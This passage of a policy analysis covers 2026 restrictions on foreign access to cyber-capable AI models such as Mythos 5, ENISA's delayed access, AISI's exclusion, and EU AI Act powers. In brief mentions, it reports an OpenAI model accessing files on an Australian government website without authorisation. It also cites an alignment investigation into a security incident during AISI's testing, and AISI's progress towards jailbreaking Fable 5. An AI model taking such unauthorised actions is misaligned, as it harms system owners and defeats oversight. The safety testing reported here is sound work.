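The wait for access mattered more to allies than the shutdown did. By 14 July, a British bank without Mythos had been waiting a little over three months (98 days) since Glasswing's launch. If attackers catch up after six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, a bank that needs four months to find and repair its flaws could no longer have finished in time. Banks that got GPT-5.5-Cyber at the start of June could have finished with up to a month to spare, if OpenAI's model found much the same flaws.

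American banks share this risk because they exchange payments with foreign banks every day. Bailey argued that no regulator could protect its own banks alone, since they are "all so heavily interconnected". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. Washington's caution could thus push allies towards suppliers it has no influence over. Harriet Rees, a British government adviser on AI in banking, recommended building relationships with AI companies in other countries, including China and France.

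The case for review is strongest when a foreign government might exploit the access and the model has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's October arrangement roughly fits this principle because it reserves joint review for Specialized Access. A ban on all foreign users is poorly targeted because it treats a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service.

### Preparing to lose access

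A partner can't prevent a directive like the one in June, and the model's developer may be unable to give notice of one, but the partner can limit the damage.

The most useful step is to build scanning tools that work with more than one model, as Mozilla did for Firefox. A partner should test the substitute model before needing it, because a weaker model may miss flaws or refuse requests. Another model from the same developer might be enough, since the June directive left Anthropic's other models running. Having a second American supplier protects a partner against action aimed at one company, but on 26 June the government was restricting new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

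An open-weight model is the safest backup because nobody can switch it off remotely. It lags behind the best closed models, which is a real disadvantage when searching for new flaws but may matter less when checking whether a repair works.

Partners should also keep their own copies of confirmed flaws, test programs and draft repairs outside the developer's service. These copies should be complete enough for an engineer to finish a repair without using the model again.

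*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Records of users' nationality wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic shut out everyone. They would help if a future order covered only some nationalities and the developer could apply it user by user. A company should take legal advice before collecting them, since employment law may limit what it can ask. It should also make sure no essential task depends on one foreign employee's access.

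Finally, a security team can try working without the model for a day. If the team can't analyse malware or test an urgent repair, it needs a substitute for the model before relying on it in an emergency.

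## Bringing in other governments' agencies, and why some join late

A foreign government agency may lack access to a restricted model because the developer never offered it, because the agency is holding back over the terms, or because a third party, usually the developer's own government, is blocking an arrangement both sides want. News reports often call all of these a lack of access, but the remedies differ. An agency without an offer has to persuade the developer. One that dislikes the terms has to negotiate, or change its own systems so that the terms matter less. If Washington is blocking access, neither step will help, and the agency needs its own government to raise the matter there.

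ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was in all three positions between April and September 2026. It advises and coordinates the member states' authorities and runs the EU's database of software vulnerabilities.

### ENISA's 156 days without Mythos

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American organisations, none based in the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. But it was willing to work with at least one foreign government, as Britain's AISI had published its test results within a week. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* summarised those results.

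By 11 May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, Regnier avoided the question, so the Commission may have caused part of the early delay itself. But the week before, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

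Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Commission officials then flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Anthropic made its offer that weekend, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The company invited ENISA to join Glasswing, which would make the agency a partner that uses the model as well as tests it.

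An ENISA spokesperson, whom Clubic identifies as Laura Heuvinck, said of access to Mythos, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Some reports in early June said ENISA already had access. On 12 June the US government's directive cut off every foreign user. The formal suspension ended after 18 days, but ENISA still had no model to test a week later, on 7 July, when ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas para acceder* (2026) reported that Brussels and Anthropic were still negotiating the conditions for the tests.

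On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The confirmation came 156 days after Glasswing's launch and about 100 days after the offer. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before the confirmation, but ENISA did not get access to that version.

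| Period in 2026 | Days | What kept ENISA out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | Anthropic had made no offer |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | The two sides had not agreed terms |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | The US directive barred all foreign users |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Terms were still open on 7 July; Anthropic was also coordinating new partners with Washington |

The last period may be a few days too long, because testing may have begun before the announcement on 10 September.

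ENISA's delay used up most of the head start over attackers. If attackers catch up six to seven months after 7 April, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, an organisation that started on 10 September had one to two months left to find and repair its flaws. Starting at the end of May would have left four to five months. The delay also affects national authorities, which look to ENISA for advice on using such models.

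### How much the data terms explain

Press reports attributed the delay after the offer to how much Anthropic would see of EU systems, the need for a secure environment on the EU side, and the American restrictions. The named officials confirmed only part of this. Heuvinck said the terms were unsettled, and Regnier said the meetings had been productive and, later, that testing had begun. Neither identified a term in dispute.

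heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* summarises a Financial Times report on the discussions. People familiar with them told the newspaper that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Clubic presents this as the main point of friction but cites no further source.

Other accounts of what held up the talks are guesses or concern a different issue. The Next Web wrote that the sticking points had not been made public but were "likely to include data sovereignty provisions". Data sovereignty is the principle that data should stay under the control and law of the place it comes from. The article gives no evidence that anybody made this demand, which is broader than the one the Financial Times described. ABC Color reported in July that the Commission wanted to stop companies from retaining sensitive information, but it described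 this as an aim of the EU's future plans and didn't say that it was holding up the talks with Anthropic.

The timing fits a dispute over data. On 9 June, nine days after the offer, Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for Mythos 5, the successor to the model it had offered ENISA. In September it began granting exemptions and announced a system that lets customers store the data themselves. ENISA's testing became public the same month. One of these changes may have settled the matter, but the two sides have not published their agreement, and the timing could be a coincidence.

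The report about a secure environment also comes from an unnamed source. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes somebody close to the talks as saying that the EU had to set up "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". This is plausible, given Anthropic's security requirements for new Glasswing partners. When Politico asked in May how the Commission would keep the model out of the wrong hands, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. "Secure access" could also mean protecting the EU's data from outsiders, including Anthropic, in which case this cause and the previous one overlap.

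The American restrictions are by far the best-documented explanation for the delay, since Anthropic published a statement on the directive and reporters obtained the government's letters. They fully explain 18 days of it, but their effect afterwards is less certain. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after Washington lifted the formal ban. Clubic adds, without naming a source, that Anthropic had wanted Washington's approval before giving any foreign government access.

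But these limits didn't keep out every foreign agency. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security incident that occurred while AISI, a British government body, was testing Mythos 5 in July, two months before ENISA's access to the model became public. Britain is a closer intelligence partner of the United States than the EU is, and Washington may have treated AISI's use more leniently because it was for evaluation. Even so, the American restrictions are unlikely to fully explain why ENISA joined late.

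On the reported dates, the data terms can explain at most 84 of the 156 days, or 54 per cent. No report places the disagreement over data before the offer, which rules out the first 54 days, and for another 18 days ENISA would have had no model to use even if it had signed everything. The security preparations and whatever influence Washington still had also account for part of the remaining 84 days. The data terms may have been the largest cause of delay after the offer, but the evidence for this is one newspaper's unnamed sources and some suggestive timing.

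### Why retention weighs more on a public agency

A company that sends its own code to Anthropic mainly risks its own secrets, and its directors can decide whether the benefit is worth it. ENISA, however, holds much information that belongs to others. Besides the vulnerability database, it is responsible for a platform on which manufacturers report flaws in their products. If someone stole those reports from a developer's storage, the victims would be manufacturers and governments that had never agreed to the developer's terms. ENISA would find it hard to accept that risk on behalf of 27 member states without asking them.

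Suppose a national tax authority tells ENISA about a flaw in software that 12 countries use to collect taxes. ENISA uses Mythos to check whether a proposed repair works. The prompt contains the code and describes the flaw, and under the default terms Anthropic keeps the prompt for at least 30 days. If the 12 countries need 60 days to install the repair, attackers could still use the flaw throughout those 30 days. A company in this position might switch the software off or change suppliers, but a state can't stop collecting taxes for two months.

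American law adds another risk. Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, and a US court could order it to preserve or hand over the record of a European agency's work. As part of the settlement that ended the June restrictions, Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity to the US government. ENISA's testers may need to write exploits, which automated checks can mistake for an attack. If human reviewers didn't catch the mistake, Anthropic could send American officials details of a weakness in a European system. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an EU negotiator would have to ask about it.

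The American public sector has less reason to worry, because its data stays within reach of its own government and its verified security teams can use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, which US citizens operate. An EU negotiator could reasonably ask for a European equivalent. Letting customers control storage would address part of the concern, but the model would still run on an American company's service.

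An agency that only evaluates a model can avoid most of these problems. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks it had built. A leak of its prompts would reveal test methods it would rather keep private, but not the layout of a British ministry's servers. This may be one reason AISI could start in April while ENISA spent the summer negotiating.

ENISA could have done the same, starting with simulated systems and published open-source code while lawyers settled the terms for everything else. It would have had to wait to look for flaws in states' private software, but it would have learned to use the model in the meantime. It may eventually have done something like this. Regnier's statement that ENISA was "testing" Mythos 5 doesn't show whether it was scanning real systems, and Techzine reports only that the agency's access is limited to defensive use.

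An agency outside a programme can also ask for the model's findings instead of access to the model. In May, Anthropic began allowing Glasswing partners to share what they found with regulators and government agencies. Clubic reports that the European Central Bank called in euro-area banks to repair flaws that Mythos had found in payment software. The Next Web describes the meeting more cautiously, as a discussion of the implications. In either case, a public authority could act on Mythos's results without sending Anthropic any prompts. But partners search their own software, so they won't find flaws in programs that only a government uses.

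### OpenAI's faster offer

OpenAI approached the EU itself in May, when George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer a new model with security capabilities. He also said OpenAI had begun contacting member states, LaCasse reports. Regnier confirmed the offer on 11 May, nearly three weeks before Anthropic made its own, and called such an offer the "ideal outcome" for the Anthropic talks too. The Commission had not yet decided whether the model should go to ENISA, its own AI Office or the department responsible for digital policy.

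In July, ABC Color reported that OpenAI had put fewer obstacles in the way of testing GPT-5.5 than Anthropic had with Mythos. By 10 September, ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA was testing Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

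The size of OpenAI's lead is unclear. These reports don't give a date for ENISA's first use of an OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6-Cyber had been available to approved defenders only since August. It is clearer that in September ENISA had OpenAI's newest model but not Anthropic's.

Data terms may not be the main cause of the delay with Anthropic, because OpenAI's default retention terms are much the same. If retention did delay the talks with Anthropic, either OpenAI was more flexible or ENISA planned to show OpenAI's models less sensitive material. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be flexible, because its main rival was getting bad press in Brussels for keeping Europe waiting.

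Clubic pointed out in June that having a second supplier gave the EU some leverage over price and data clauses. An agency can best use that leverage before it signs with either company. It should ask both for their terms at the same time and start work with whichever first offers acceptable ones.

### AISI's early access, exclusion and return

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5's safeguards by June and Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, although it gave similar American organisations access. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

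The companies may have had little choice. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

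This explanation has firmer support than the ones for ENISA's delay. A senior US official described the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both spoke anonymously, but they represent the two governments concerned. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use that model. The company was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners in the US and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

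The US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release around the start of September. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

According to the official, Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This applies the head-start argument to governments, giving American defenders access before allied ones. The argument makes some sense if a model could leak from an ally's agency, and each extra organisation with access adds some risk. But AISI had handled every earlier Anthropic model, and its work also helps Americans. Its progress towards jailbreaking Fable 5, for instance, is a warning to anyone who relies on that model's safeguards. A developer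 that learns of such a weakness only after launch has to fix it while the public is using the model.

Allies also face some of the danger from models they can't test. According to Business Standard, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in the same week that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation.

AISI was excluded from Anthropic's Mythos models for no more than ten weeks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the institute again examined the underlying model. This doesn't show that Washington had withdrawn its request, because American testers may have gone first. AISI still has no legal power to insist on testing a model if the developer or the White House refuses, because developers give it access voluntarily.

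### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU does have such a power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect public safety or society as a whole. The Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that if a developer doesn't comply with the rules on these risks, the Commission can request information about a model, request access to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce the risks, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. As a last resort, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web was therefore wrong to write in June that the Act gave European regulators no way to force an American developer to hand over a model.

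Access under the Act would still be very different from membership of a partner programme:

| | Partner programme | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | ENISA, or any other organisation the developer accepts | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Purpose | Finding and repairing flaws in the organisation's own systems | Checking the model's risks and the developer's safeguards |
| If the developer refuses | The organisation can only keep negotiating | The Commission can impose fines or act against the model's sale |
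| What the EU side has to reveal | Possibly private code and unfixed flaws | Mostly its test material |

The Act would therefore give the Commission evaluator access. It doesn't entitle ENISA to use Mythos to scan a ministry's software, which is the main benefit of being a partner.

LaCasse reports that Regnier said in May that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers began. ENISA's access became public 39 days after they began. The powers may have encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and ENISA does not enforce the Act.

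A restricted model might also fall outside the Act. In April the law firm CMS noted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and thought Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption for Glasswing. That argument weakened in June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The Commission could now ask to evaluate Fable, and could argue that it also needs the version without safeguards to see what the safeguards are holding back.

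An order from Washington would be harder to overcome. If the US government barred foreign access again while the Commission demanded it, Anthropic would have to choose between European fines and American criminal penalties. It would presumably obey its own government. The Commission could then force the model off the European market, but European companies that use it for defence would lose it too.

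Access to a model is of little use to an agency without people who can test it. LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials inside the AI Office thought it was understaffed. In November the office brought in a group led by the consultancy Capgemini that includes Wavestone, another consultancy, and France's national testing laboratory. The group will develop tests of offensive hacking ability and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to IT Pro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The EU's AI rules had faced their first enforcement test a month earlier, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

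### The access blueprint and the testing platform

The European Commission accepts that developers may have good reasons to restrict a model. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, and Anthropic has signed the code. But in its July action plan, the Commission objected that developers often don't reveal how they choose who gets access. To address this, it announced a "European Blueprint for structured access", due in the last quarter of 2026.

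The blueprint will guide developers on giving European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It will include criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers, and security conditions they should meet. The Commission also wants developers to tell it early about planned programmes, and organisations with access to share what they learn. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said the blueprint would help both sides decide who gets access "and on which terms" (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

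The blueprint could shorten negotiations like ENISA's. If the EU had decided in April which body should receive such a model and how that body would protect it, the talks in June could have begun with the data terms. The most useful addition would be a standard clause on what a developer may keep when a public agency uses its model. The first agency to negotiate such a clause could save the others months of work. But the blueprint creates no obligations for developers, so it can't make them offer access.

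It cannot overrule the US government either, though it is to include measures in case a developer or foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states. A joint buyer might get better terms than 27 separate buyers, but a single US order could then cut off every member state.

The action plan's other main project is a secure testing platform, which ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are due to develop by the end of the year. Companies and public authorities will be able to use it to try AI models on simulated versions of critical systems. The Commission distinguishes this from evaluation under the AI Act. The platform is meant to test how well a model performs tasks such as detecting an intrusion in a power network, while a separate EU centre, planned for 2027, is meant to assess the risks of the models themselves.

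Participants will have to pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so the platform won't help a hospital that Anthropic has turned down get access to Mythos. It could help more with the data problem, because prompts about a simulated hospital network reveal much less than prompts about a real one. The developer's retention terms would presumably still apply, but an agency could accept them more easily while it learns how the model behaves.

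The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November, still describes the blueprint and the platform as future work. At the time of that update, the Commission had a little over five weeks to meet its own deadline.

ENISA has meanwhile been testing models from the French company Mistral, which Washington can't cut off access to as easily as American ones. In October it was examining how well they find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade* reports that Virkkunen had argued in July that Europe can't depend only on foreign products for capabilities crucial to its security. ENISA can now run the same tasks on Mistral's models, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and measure how much a European agency would lose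 without the American models.
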